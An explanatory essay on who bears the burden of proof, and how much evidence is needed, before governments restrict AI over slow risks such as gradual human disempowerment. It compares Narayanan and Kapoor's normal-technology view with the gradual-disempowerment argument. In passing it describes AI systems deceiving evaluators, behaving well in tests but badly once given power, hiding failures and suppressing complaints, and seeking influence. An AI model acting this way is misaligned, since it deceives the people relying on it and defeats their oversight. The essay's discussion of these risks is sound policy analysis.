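# Burden of proof and standards of evidence for slow AI risks

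## The dispute and the terms it uses

Slow AI risks are harms that would build up over years or decades as firms, governments and individuals hand more of their work and decisions to artificial intelligence. Such a harm has no particular date and no single culprit. A bank may have good reasons to automate its loan decisions, as may a ministry that automates its correspondence or a newspaper that automates its first drafts. Together, though, such choices could leave ordinary people with much less say over the economy and the state. By the time everyone can see the loss, those who want to reverse it may no longer be able to.

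Evidence of slow harm from AI comes late, almost by definition, but a government that restricts AI before the evidence arrives gives up real benefits to prevent something that may never happen. Two groups of writers, both of which expect AI to change society gradually, disagree about how much a government needs to know before it restricts the technology and who has to supply that knowledge.

### Proof, precaution and the evidence dilemma

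Lawyers separate two questions that ordinary talk of "proof" conflates. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be for that side to meet its burden.

Suppose a company suspects its accountant of stealing. In a criminal trial, the prosecution bears the burden of proof and must prove the theft beyond reasonable doubt. If the company sues to get its money back, the company bears the burden, but in an English or American civil court it generally has to show only that the theft is more likely than not. If the evidence makes the theft 75 per cent likely, the company should therefore win its lawsuit, but the accountant should be acquitted in the criminal trial. The standards differ because criminal law treats convicting an innocent person as much worse than acquitting a thief, while in a dispute over money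 a mistake in either direction is roughly as bad.

Both questions come up for AI. A legislature could place the burden on whoever wants a restriction or on the company that wants to deploy a system, and it could pair either choice with a strict or lenient standard. Unlike a court, which must decide on the evidence in front of it, a government can wait, pay for research, or pass a small measure now and a larger one later. But AI keeps spreading in the meantime, so waiting has consequences too.

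Precaution means restricting an activity because of harm that is anticipated but not yet shown. A licence requirement for powerful AI models would be precautionary if it took effect before any such model had hurt anybody. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight Institute at Columbia University, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that precaution is sometimes warranted. But they argue that its justification "needs to be stronger", because the government is acting without clear evidence that the harm will come, or come in the form it predicts. In legal terms, they put the burden of proof on the side that wants to restrict, and they raise the standard of evidence when the harm is only anticipated, though they don't specify by how much. Their examples are cyberattacks and biological weapons, so anyone who applies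 the rule to a slow loss of human influence is extending it.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments deciding whether to act early or wait. AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Acting early may lead policymakers to adopt ineffective or harmful measures, which can become entrenched, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The report grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and draws on more than 100 experts and on nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations.

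Bengio and colleagues say the dilemma arises because researchers cannot yet reliably predict or explain what AI models will do, and because developers keep much of what they know to themselves. Market incentives worsen it, since companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are "diffuse, delayed, or difficult to trace back to their source", a description that closely fits slow risks. The report recommends no policy, and the dilemma by itself favours neither side. People from both sides worked on the report. Kapoor was in the writing group, as were Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, two of the leading writers on gradual disempowerment, and Narayanan was a senior adviser.

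The word "evidence" is also ambiguous. If it means only observed harm, nobody can have evidence of a catastrophe that has not yet occurred. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses a wider meaning, under which sound policy draws on observed harms and also on prediction and analysis "grounded in technical methods and historical experience", including simulations and adversarial tests. This wider meaning allows arguments about slow risks to count as evidence but leaves open how much weight they should carry.

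### The two groups, and a third

The normal-technology authors are Narayanan, Kapoor and those who share their view that governments should treat AI like earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. Their founding text, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute in April 2025, argues that the large economic and social effects of AI will take decades, because companies must first turn new methods into products, and people and organisations must then change their habits to use them. The essay classes catastrophic misalignment (an advanced AI system acting against its makers' intentions, with disastrous results) as a "speculative risk", one whose true size may be zero. Its policy argument starts from the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Narayanan and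 Kapoor favour building resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, and oppose most nonproliferation policies, which limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is important and can do serious harm. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they reject the label "AI skeptics" and point out that their earlier Knight Institute essay compares AI to electricity in its second sentence. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes advanced AI as "a transformative general-purpose technology". The Knight Institute essay lists many slow harms, including rising inequality, concentration of power, erosion of social trust and democratic backsliding. Narayanan and Kapoor judge these "unlikely to be existential, but … still extremely serious", and write that they matter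 far more than the catastrophic risks if AI is normal technology. Their dispute with the other group is therefore narrower than it can look, and concerns how far the damage could go, whether people could repair it, and what would justify restrictions in advance.

Structural theorists attribute AI risk to competition, incentives and institutions, while other writers focus on one system's malfunction or one person's misuse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the structural view. It argues, in six linked claims, that economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they needed human participation, and that AI will remove that need. A firm that keeps people in jobs that AI does better and more cheaply loses ground to a firm that does not, and governments face similar pressures. This is called selection pressure,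 the tendency of competition to spread whatever practices help firms or states outdo their rivals. Gradual disempowerment is the slow and possibly permanent loss of human influence that would result, even if no AI rebelled. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss could become "effectively irreversible" and concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

Their position is hard to support with direct evidence, as they partly acknowledge. They write that people find it hard to see how much depends on institutions' need for human labour and thought, because no one has ever observed a society without that need. A demand for demonstrated harm is therefore very hard for them to meet, so they argue from history, economics and incentives instead. One of their co-authors, David Krueger, has also criticised the demand directly. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger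 and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks, and that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries once used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They recommend that regulators begin with evidence-seeking policy, meaning rules whose main purpose is to produce information about AI's risks, such as disclosure and incident reporting. Narayanan and Kapoor, on the other side of the dispute, also recommend such policies and use the same term.

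*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others that also appeared in April 2025, represents a third position. It predicts that AI will transform the world radically within about a decade, with a sharp acceleration once AI systems automate AI research. *Gradual Disempowerment* does not depend on this fast risk, but structural theorists can use some of the *AI 2027* camp's objections to the normal-technology view. Alexander disputed Narayanan and Kapoor's account of how quickly AI spreads, and made recursive self-improvement (AI systems that build better AI systems) a central point of disagreement. If he is right on either count, institutions will have less time to notice a slow harm and react to it. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that his response mostly talked past them, because they think the limits on AI's impact lie outside the technology. However, in *What will be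 left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) wrote that the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, and gave recursive self-improvement as his example.

### From the SB 1047 veto to the exchange with Thompson

The camps took shape during a fight over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of large AI models, and the companies that supply them with computing power, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill selected models by cost and size, although smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He added that any California rule "must be based on empirical evidence and science", but agreed with the bill's author that the state could not afford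 to wait for a major catastrophe before acting. The letter therefore contains both sides of the evidence dilemma, and Newsom did not specify how much evidence would have been enough.

In a California State Senate press release, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, complained that Governor Newsom called the risks urgent but also counselled caution. He called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". Newsom enlisted the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other researchers to work on what he called an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of the most advanced models, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

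Narayanan and Kapoor later wrote that people who doubted the catastrophic risks first came together as a camp during this debate. Some opponents of the bill were companies protecting their interests. In the pair's experience, many of the scholars who opposed it did so because they thought the government was exceeding its legitimate authority for reasons that convinced only people who already accepted the bill's premises. Their objection was about the burden of proof, though few of them used the phrase.

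The main texts are *Gradual Disempowerment*, published in January 2025, and Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published that April. In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the *AI 2027* authors issued a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, agreeing on several near-term forecasts and policies. The statement brings Narayanan and Kapoor closer to people who fear a fast transformation, but the dispute about slow harm is unchanged because none of the *Gradual Disempowerment* authors took part.

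In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson praised the normal-technology essay in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) and granted that it fitted much of the economic evidence, such as average growth and US unemployment below 5 per cent. But he concluded that AI is abnormal because its dangerous capabilities emerge in ways that even developers do not foresee, and that this could justify keeping some products off the market. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in their Knight Institute essay on extraordinary intervention. Thompson's concern is sudden misuse rather than slow risks, but the reply contains Kapoor and Narayanan's plainest statement of what a government owes the people it restricts.

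### Where the sides part

More data like Thompson's economic figures may not end the argument, because the two sides interpret such data differently. Normal-technology authors see ordinary growth and low unemployment as signs that AI is behaving like earlier technologies. Kulveit and colleagues expect that an economy could look healthy on the usual measures, and even grow fast, while human influence over it declined. The two sides therefore disagree about whether anyone would notice the harm in time, as well as about the harm itself. Narayanan and Kapoor would track how quickly people adopt AI for consequential tasks, and they want policymakers to be ready to change course. Structural theorists doubt that the usual measures would reveal the harm, or that the people monitoring them would still be able to act.

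The two sides also draw different lessons from the same history. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that electrification took decades to raise productivity because factory owners had to redesign their plants around it, and they expect AI to meet similar delays. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people other work to move into, but that AI may not. Economic models and arguments from selection pressure can show what would follow if AI left people no such work, but only from assumptions that the other side can reject. Narayanan and Kapoor already reject numerical estimates of AI risk, arguing that forecasters have neither a set of similar past events nor a precise model from which to derive them.

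Both sides of the dispute can point to something that might be hard to undo. The structural theorists can argue that a society can wait for better evidence if it can still recover from a mistake, and that a strategy of resilience assumes it can recover. In the Knight Institute reply to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan fear that restrictions could turn into "a permanent expansion of government powers". How strong the evidence should be depends partly on which loss would be larger and harder to reverse, and partly on whether, while that is unknown, the burden of proof falls on the people who would restrict AI or on the people who would hand it the work.

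## The case for asking for evidence before restricting AI

In a footnote to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict AI. They argue that people who call for restrictive policies rely on high estimates of the risk, so those people have to defend the estimates, including against the suspicion that they are too high. "The burden of evidence is thus asymmetric," they write. The essay is about human extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor developed most of their standard with sudden catastrophe in mind, so it fits slow harm less well.

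### Speculative risk

In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. That figure reflected the limits of their measurements. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further observation settled which. If an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10 per cent, more observation probably won't settle the question, because the outcome depends on crises and decisions that haven't happened yet.

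In their Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor use this contrast to define a speculative risk as one where we don't know whether the true probability is zero but could find out through observation or research. This definition covers YR4 but not nuclear war.

Catastrophic misalignment is by far the most speculative of the risks Narayanan and Kapoor discuss. Their example is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that takes over the world's resources to make paperclips. They argue that this could happen only if somebody gave enormous power to a system that takes its instructions absurdly literally, and that such a system would have failed at smaller jobs long before. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it. A subtler worry is that a system might behave well in tests and badly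 once it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard this as an engineering problem that developers can study and reduce.

The label matters for policy because it makes research a response to the risk. If research can show whether the dangerous assumptions hold for real systems, a government that funds it is already doing something useful. Narayanan and Kapoor want more money for research on risks, including how attackers actually use AI, because they find that strikingly little is known about this. They want officials to tell researchers what kinds of evidence would help them decide. They would also judge every AI policy partly by how it affects the ability to gather evidence. For instance, open models let outsiders study the risks, while closed ones may be easier to monitor.

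### Why they reject the probability estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the available estimates of AI extinction risk have no foundation, so a government can't use them to weigh that risk as it would any other. A car insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form what statisticians call a reference class. Different data might shift the estimate by 20 per cent or so, which an insurer can tolerate. People have proposed the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes for extinction caused by AI. We can't infer from any of them whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

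The other way to estimate a risk is to deduce it from a reliable model, as astronomers can for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to ruin world agriculture. AI risk depends on technological progress and on how people govern it, and nobody has a comparable model of either. Some forecasters assume that a human-level system would need about as much computation as a human brain, then make further assumptions about the brain. Even if those assumptions were right, nobody could infer from them whether people would lose control of the system.

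That leaves personal judgement, which varies enormously. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent. A quarter of the experts put it at or below 0.25 per cent, and another quarter at or above 12 per cent. Among forecasters with strong records in other fields, the median was 0.38 per cent, and the lowest quarter gave answers too close to zero to read off the published chart. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that the upper quartile of the experts and the lower quartile of the forecasters differ by a factor of at least 100.

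Some argue that track records can't tell us whom to believe. In their example, two forecasters both know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly. The other does the same but never goes below 1 per cent, and so greatly overstates the chance of a one-in-a-million disaster. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this affects only about one forecast in a hundred, and the second forecaster scores only slightly worse than the first.

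If ε is the 1 per cent floor, the two forecasters' average scores differ by an amount of order ε² under the logarithmic scoring rule, which grades a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The noise in an average over N forecasts shrinks only as 1/√N, so telling the two apart takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, the difference is of order ε³, and the number of forecasts needed rises to about a trillion.

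Those figures assume that the two people forecast different events. If they answered the same questions, most of the noise would cancel, and roughly a hundred thousand questions would be enough under either rule. That is still far too many for a human forecaster to answer, so the argument still holds.

Some governments do ask for numbers about events with few precedents. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and wants the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The requirement shows that officials find such estimates useful, but not that the estimates are accurate. The precedent also helps less with slow harm, because a gradual loss of influence over the state, unlike an attack, has no date or damage bill.

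In the 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction. A reader commenting on the essay asks how they can know which way a restriction would push that risk if nobody can estimate it. They can't, at least not by the methods they allow, so their case against restriction has to rest on something other than a forecast of their own.

### What a government owes the people it restricts

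The case for asking for evidence before restricting AI rests mainly on Narayanan and Kapoor's liberal principle that restrictions should not be based on beliefs reasonable people can reject. Political philosophers call this requirement public justification. In Narayanan and Kapoor's example, someone who offers odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't owe anyone a reason, because listeners can ignore the odds. But a policymaker who acts on a forecast imposes it on people who never accepted it, so the policymaker must be able to explain the forecast, and that explanation has to come from the forecaster.

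The more a policy burdens people, the more a government must explain it, especially if the burden falls mostly on some of them. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a ban on open releases of AI models, which would make the companies and individuals who benefit from open models give them up because of a speculative future risk. They don't object to private firms using extinction forecasts in their own decisions. When the stakes are lower, as when a government only wants to prepare for economic disruption, they think it matters less whether every reasonable person would accept its forecast.

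They think disagreements about AI are unlikely to go away, so they advise policymakers to prefer measures that people with very different values can accept and that still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

This is a good argument against a ban that rests on one camp's forecast. It does less to protect people from a slow loss of influence, because it constrains only the state. Under this principle, a bank that replaces its loan officers with software owes the public no justification, however many others do the same. Reasonable people could reject the belief that institutions will keep serving people they no longer need, but they can't stop automation on those grounds, because no one has to prove that belief before automating.

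The principle has some force when the government itself is automating. An agency that lets an AI system refuse a benefit claim is exercising public power, and the claimant can fairly ask for reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves criticize hasty adoption by governments, citing a New York City chatbot that told businesses to break the law.

### Extraordinary interventions

In their 2026 reply to Thompson, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan turn these ideas into something closer to a test. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it has three features:

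- It is precautionary.
- It limits the liberty of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, as when a government restricts a company's model because criminals might misuse it.
- It bypasses normal governance, for instance through an emergency declaration or executive order.

A measure can be extraordinary without having all three features, but the more of them it has, the stronger the justification it needs. It is also more extraordinary if a viable, less restrictive alternative exists.

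This sliding scale leaves room for precaution. Kapoor and Narayanan put voluntary evaluations of models before release fairly low on it, and say that these could give defenders time to prepare if done well. They call US export controls on chips a modest intervention about which reasonable people can disagree, though they doubt that the controls keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation for long. They fear measures like licensing regimes that let officials decide which models anyone may release. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, they and three of the *AI 2027* authors supported, without waiting for a disaster, a rule that would keep AI from controlling critical systems autonomously.

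By Kapoor and Narayanan's criteria, some precautionary laws against slow harm should need much less justification than a licence for AI models. Suppose a legislature, after ordinary debate, requires a human official to review every refusal of a welfare claim. The law is precautionary if it comes before any demonstrated harm, but it restricts the agency that would do the harm, and it goes through normal governance. Kapoor and Narayanan might still dislike the drafting, since they warn that rules which sharply separate fully automated decisions from all others discourage new forms of human oversight. A legislature could meet that objection by drafting the law better.

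Responsibility gets harder to assign as the harm gets larger. No single bank or ministry is directly responsible for a whole society's loss of influence, so a broad tax or limit on automation would restrict many people who contributed very little to it. How extraordinary such a measure is depends on whether a small share in a collective harm counts as responsibility. Kapoor and Narayanan's examples don't settle this, because they involve criminals misusing somebody else's product.

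### Resilience and its competitor

Narayanan and Kapoor would require evidence before restricting AI, but they also want governments to act now. They draw on Marchant and Stevens, two scholars of technology governance, who distinguish four ways to deal with an emerging technology. Risk analysis and precaution are used before harm occurs, while liability and resilience deal with harm that does occur. Both pairs agree that methods that require officials to know the risks before deployment are poorly suited to AI. Resilience requires less foresight, although most of the work has to happen before anything goes wrong.

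Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's programme consists of unglamorous measures that they expect to help whatever AI turns out to be. These include protecting the free press and fair labour markets, hiring technical experts into government, requiring developers of high-stakes systems to disclose more, building early warning systems, and protecting whistleblowers. Narayanan and Kapoor would also promote competition through open models, but cautiously and with readiness to change course, because they accept that it could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

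Kapoor and Narayanan think nonproliferation would be both hard to enforce and dangerous. Nuclear controls could target enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that is hard to get around, but the main techniques for building AI are public, and they say rivals can match the leading models within months. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to restrict open models, then access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. The danger is that if everyone depended on a few approved models, one flaw could affect all their users, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

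Restricting powerful AI to a few companies also concentrates the market, and concentrated power is one of the slow harms that both groups fear. Structural theorists therefore have their own reasons to be wary of nonproliferation, and most of the structural argument is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's case against it.

The resilience programme's weak point is delivery. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government's record is underwhelming, and blame accumulated veto points and excessive procedure. In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues still called resilience the most neglected defence and said that institutions need serious reform. A month later, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warned in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that AI was becoming integral to the core functions of US critical infrastructure faster than anyone could safeguard it.

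Under Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 test, a restriction needs extra justification when a "viable" alternative exists, so restrictions become easier to justify if governments can't build resilience. They seem to anticipate this, writing that policymakers can either invest heavily in resilience or "be forced to take extraordinary actions" that cost more and work less well.

### Nuclear war, COVID-19 and the reply

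Scott Alexander and his co-authors reject the category of speculative risk in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a response from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. They first argue that the distinction between speculative and other risks is incoherent, because estimates of the risk of nuclear war are disputed too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the lower quartile of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 was 16 per cent and the upper quartile was 40 per cent. Two other groups of skilled forecasters gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war that differed tenfold. They add that someone with perfect foreknowledge would give nuclear war and AI catastrophe each a probability of either 0 or 100 per cent. Both outcomes might depend on facts we don't know, such as whether China's leader, Xi Jinping, plans to invade Taiwan soon or whether future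 AIs will behave like agents.

The numbers only partly support this. Forty is two and a half times 16, whereas the AI experts' upper quartile in the 2022 tournament was 48 times their lower one, and Alexander and his co-authors accept that AI is the harder case. In any case, Narayanan and Kapoor's definition depends on whether the risk might be zero and whether we could find out through research, not on how much forecasters disagree.

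The point about unknown facts is a stronger objection. Good intelligence about Xi's plans would reduce the uncertainty about nuclear war, so both kinds of uncertainty can occur in the same risk. Narayanan and Kapoor had already conceded in 2024 that reference classes differ by degree. The category may still help sort clear cases like YR4, but it is a weak basis for treating one risk as a research question and another as a reason to act.

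The other objection is that even a coherent category would encourage a disastrous habit of mind. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about COVID-19. "Growthers" extrapolated from the rapid spread in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" thought very bad outcomes were unlikely because most things, most of the time, don't change quickly. Alexander had documented people at the time saying there was "no evidence" that the virus could cause a pandemic, because the prediction still required assumptions. The AI Futures Project concludes that people who are very uncertain shouldn't act as though they were certain of safety. It acknowledges that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing.

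This criticism seems right when applied to anyone who says "no evidence, so no action". But Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly deny that governments should do nothing, and they complain that governments underinvest in pandemic prevention. Better preparation would have helped in 2020 even if no one had won the argument about Wuhan. People also draw conflicting lessons from the pandemic. Lind (2026), in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, cites it as a warning against rushed regulation and would rely mainly on existing law.

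COVID-19 is an odd guide to slow harm because cases multiplied within days, so waiting a few weeks did great harm and also made clear who was right. Alexander and his co-authors give a closer example, antibiotic resistance. Decades of careless prescribing produced bacteria that almost no drug can kill. Even there, laboratories could measure resistance as it spread.

Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that Alexander talks past them rests on the central causal claim in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argue that many steps separate an improvement in AI from any effect on society, and that harm arises when people deploy the technology, so people can intervene at many points. If they are right, evidence should accumulate before a catastrophe, and asking for it is less of a gamble than the COVID-19 comparison implies.

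That answers the charge of recklessness reasonably well, but not the charge of incoherence, because we can't use a long causal chain to tell which risks are speculative. Kapoor and colleagues now also pay more attention to recursive self-improvement, which they barely discussed in 2025. By November 2026, they had made measuring it the first item on the research agenda of their new organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab.

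### Is gradual disempowerment a speculative risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor do not classify slow systemic harm as speculative. They expect it to come from people and organisations using AI to advance their own interests, which amplifies existing instabilities. They cite the harsh working conditions and inequality of the Industrial Revolution as a precedent. They compare their concern with the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" existential risk, in which many AI-induced threats gradually erode political and economic structures. They say Kasirzadeh's account still relies heavily on hostile actors such as cyberattackers, while theirs is "simply about the current path of capitalism". Their view of what causes the harm is therefore very close to that of the structural theorists.

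Gradual disempowerment starts with the kinds of harm on that list and ends in a permanent loss of human influence, which they consider unlikely. Their definition of "speculative" fits some steps of the argument better than others. It arguably fits the question of whether AI can take over nearly all the work that makes people useful to institutions, because the answer may be no and experience with AI should help us find out. Whether institutions would stop serving people they no longer need is more like nuclear war, because it depends on future elections, court rulings and political bargains that research can't observe in advance.

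This weakens the argument for doing the research first. Waiting makes sense for an asteroid because a few more observations will settle whether it will hit Earth. If research won't settle the political half of the problem, a government can't justify delay by promising an answer later. It can still refuse to restrict AI because the restriction would be costly or hard to justify to those it binds, but those reasons don't depend on whether the risk is speculative.

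The causal account also has a problem here. The people who control deployment mostly want to stop a terrorist from misusing a chatbot. But if the danger is that firms and ministries will hand too much of their work to AI, those people expect to gain from the deployment that creates it. There are still points at which to intervene, but someone outside those organisations may have to do it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also judge that slow harms are unlikely to be existential. They have no reference class or precise model to support this, which is their complaint about other people's forecasts. They could answer that the burden of proof isn't on them, because they don't propose to restrict anyone based on this judgement. That works as a defence against calls for a ban, but it is less help to a government deciding how much resilience to build. A government that prepares for inequality and job losses,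 but not for a permanent loss of public control, is relying on their judgement even if it restricts nobody.

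## The case for acting before the loss of human influence is observed

Kulveit and colleagues argue that as people lose influence over their institutions, they also lose the means to get it back. If so, a government that waits for clear evidence may no longer be able to act on it. In October 2026, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* reported researchers' view that the time to prepare is now. The machine-learning conference ICML published a version of the argument in 2025 as a position paper, a format researchers use to defend a view, titled *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Nobody has run an experiment that shows the loss would happen, so readers have to judge each step of the argument.

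### The six claims

When Kulveit and colleagues call an economy or a state "aligned", they mean that it broadly gives people what they want, whether or not it is just. Some of their six claims describe the world today, some are conditional on what future AI can do, and some are inferences from the rest:

1. Economies, states and cultures are fairly well aligned with people, but nothing guarantees that they will stay that way. This is an observation about today, though people disagree about how well their own country does.
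2. People keep these systems aligned by deliberate acts such as voting, and also by supplying labour and thought that the systems can't do without. Anyone can observe the deliberate acts today. How much protection people get from being needed is an inference from history.
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, people will find it harder to steer them, and the systems may drift away from what people want. This is conditional on AI that can replace most human work.
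4. Where a system already rewards behaviour that harms people, AI may pursue the reward more effectively. The bad incentives exist today, and the rest is conditional on future AI.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can worsen the others. Companies already use money to influence laws. That such influence would outweigh any correction in a society run largely by AI is an inference.
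6. If the systems drift far enough, especially together, people will be unable to command resources or influence events, and may even be unable to keep themselves alive. This is an inference from the other five.

Someone could accept everything here that is observable today and still reject the conclusion.

### Control by choice and control by being needed

People exercise explicit control on purpose, through voting, strikes, boycotts and consumer choice. Implicit control exists because institutions can't function without people, even if nobody is trying to steer them. A government that wants a productive economy has a reason to pay for schools. A dictator needs soldiers and police officers, who can refuse an order. Harmful ideologies have tended to die out if they ruined the communities that believed in them.

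In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to labour for more than a century. Kulveit and colleagues take these figures as a sign that the economy still consists mainly of people producing things for other people.

Implicit control is easy to miss because nobody has to exercise it. It is also hard to measure, because researchers usually measure a factor's effect by comparing cases with and without it, and every state so far has needed large numbers of people. Some, such as states that live on oil revenue, have needed them less, but none has managed without human soldiers, officials and workers. The lack of a comparison case is also a problem for Kulveit and colleagues. Nobody has shown how much effect implicit control has, and law, habit or moral conviction may matter more than they suppose.

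In a hypothetical country, the government collects $100 billion a year, $80 billion from workers' wages and spending and $20 billion from company profits. A mass strike that halved what workers paid would cost the government 40 per cent of its revenue, even before companies lost any profits. Twenty years later, AI does most of the work, and the government collects $200 billion, with $40 billion from workers and $160 billion from companies that run AI systems. The same strike would now cost it 10 per cent of its revenue, and most companies would keep operating. Explicit control looks intact because the constitution hasn't changed and everyone still has a vote, but the government has lost one of its main reasons to keep workers healthy, educated and content.

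### Why the usual figures could look good

People in this imaginary country might be better off than before. With twice the revenue, the government can pay every citizen a yearly grant, and AI may make its services faster and its streets safer. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, meaning that people keep or gain wealth in absolute terms while their share of influence over the economy, culture or the state shrinks. An economist who looked only at growth and living standards would miss this loss of influence.

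Under absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs or lose basic freedoms. AI companies might outbid households for land and electricity, and a government that no longer depended on its citizens might let its payments to them fall behind prices. Kulveit and colleagues describe how this could happen, but they don't estimate how likely a society is to pass from relative to absolute disempowerment. A critic can accept that people may lose relative influence without expecting them to end up destitute.

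Wages might not give much warning either. In a simplified projection that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Korinek and Suh, wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave another reason to distrust good figures in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure quickly, and institutions already favour such goals. A police force might use AI to reduce reported crime, and eventually hide its failures and suppress complaints instead of preventing crime. For a while, people would notice and improve the measure, until the system became too complex for them to do so unaided. By then, officials checking the crime statistics would be looking at the same figures that AI had learned to improve. Christiano expected people to be "getting richer for a while" and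 thought there might never be a clear moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

Christiano described a world in which developers fail to make AI systems do what people intend. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence even if each system did what its owner asked. Better alignment techniques could therefore do a lot to prevent Christiano's scenario, but a government funded by AI profits could still have little reason to serve its citizens.

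Christiano also discusses AI systems that seek influence for themselves, and warns that a society that handles small failures well may never get a medium-sized warning. This complicates Narayanan and Kapoor's programme of resilience, because people who repair each small harm promptly may have less evidence of the pattern behind those harms. Small harms are still worth repairing, but a good record of repairs is less reassuring than it seems.

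### Why other institutions might not repair the damage

If the economy stops serving people, the state can step in. Voters in the imaginary country might see workers' share of income falling and elect a party that taxes AI companies more heavily and raises the grant. This would restore their incomes but make them depend on the state for money. The state would in turn depend on AI companies, which could threaten to leave if they disliked a new law. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. The job of protecting people moves from the labour market to a government that is itself under pressure.

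*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) has this difficulty. It urges legislators to tax AI use before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. But the tax also makes governments more reliant on AI for revenue, which, according to the paper, is what would weaken that incentive. The tax may still be worthwhile because people without wages need an income, but it doesn't restore the leverage their work gave them.

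Kulveit has complained that critics keep shifting the job of preserving human influence from one institution to another. Someone who doubts the market trusts the state to redistribute, and someone who doubts the state trusts culture or democracy to restrain it. Each answer is reasonable on its own, but AI may weaken all these institutions at once. Suppose the market, the state and the press each have a 20 per cent chance of failing to protect people. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that all three fail is 0.8 per cent. If they would all fail for the same reason, because none of them depends on people any more, the chance is close to 20 per cent.

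The complaint is fair against anyone who assumes that the next institution is sound, but it doesn't show that no institution can help. Kulveit and colleagues rightly say that the links between institutions don't inherently protect human values, but people can use the same links to repair damage. Voters, unions and courts have often restrained companies. Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios of gradual loss leave out meaningful opposition.

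Owning AI systems could protect people, but shares are worth something only while a state enforces property rights, so this protection depends on the state just as political ones do. The podcaster Rob Wiblin suggested to Duvenaud that if people own all the AI systems, the profits will flow back to them and make them richer and in a sense more empowered than ever. Duvenaud thought it was a great idea to set up such protections. Christiano, however, imagined investors whose profits kept growing while their advisers deceived them about what their money was achieving. Ownership would also give no protection to people who have no shares.

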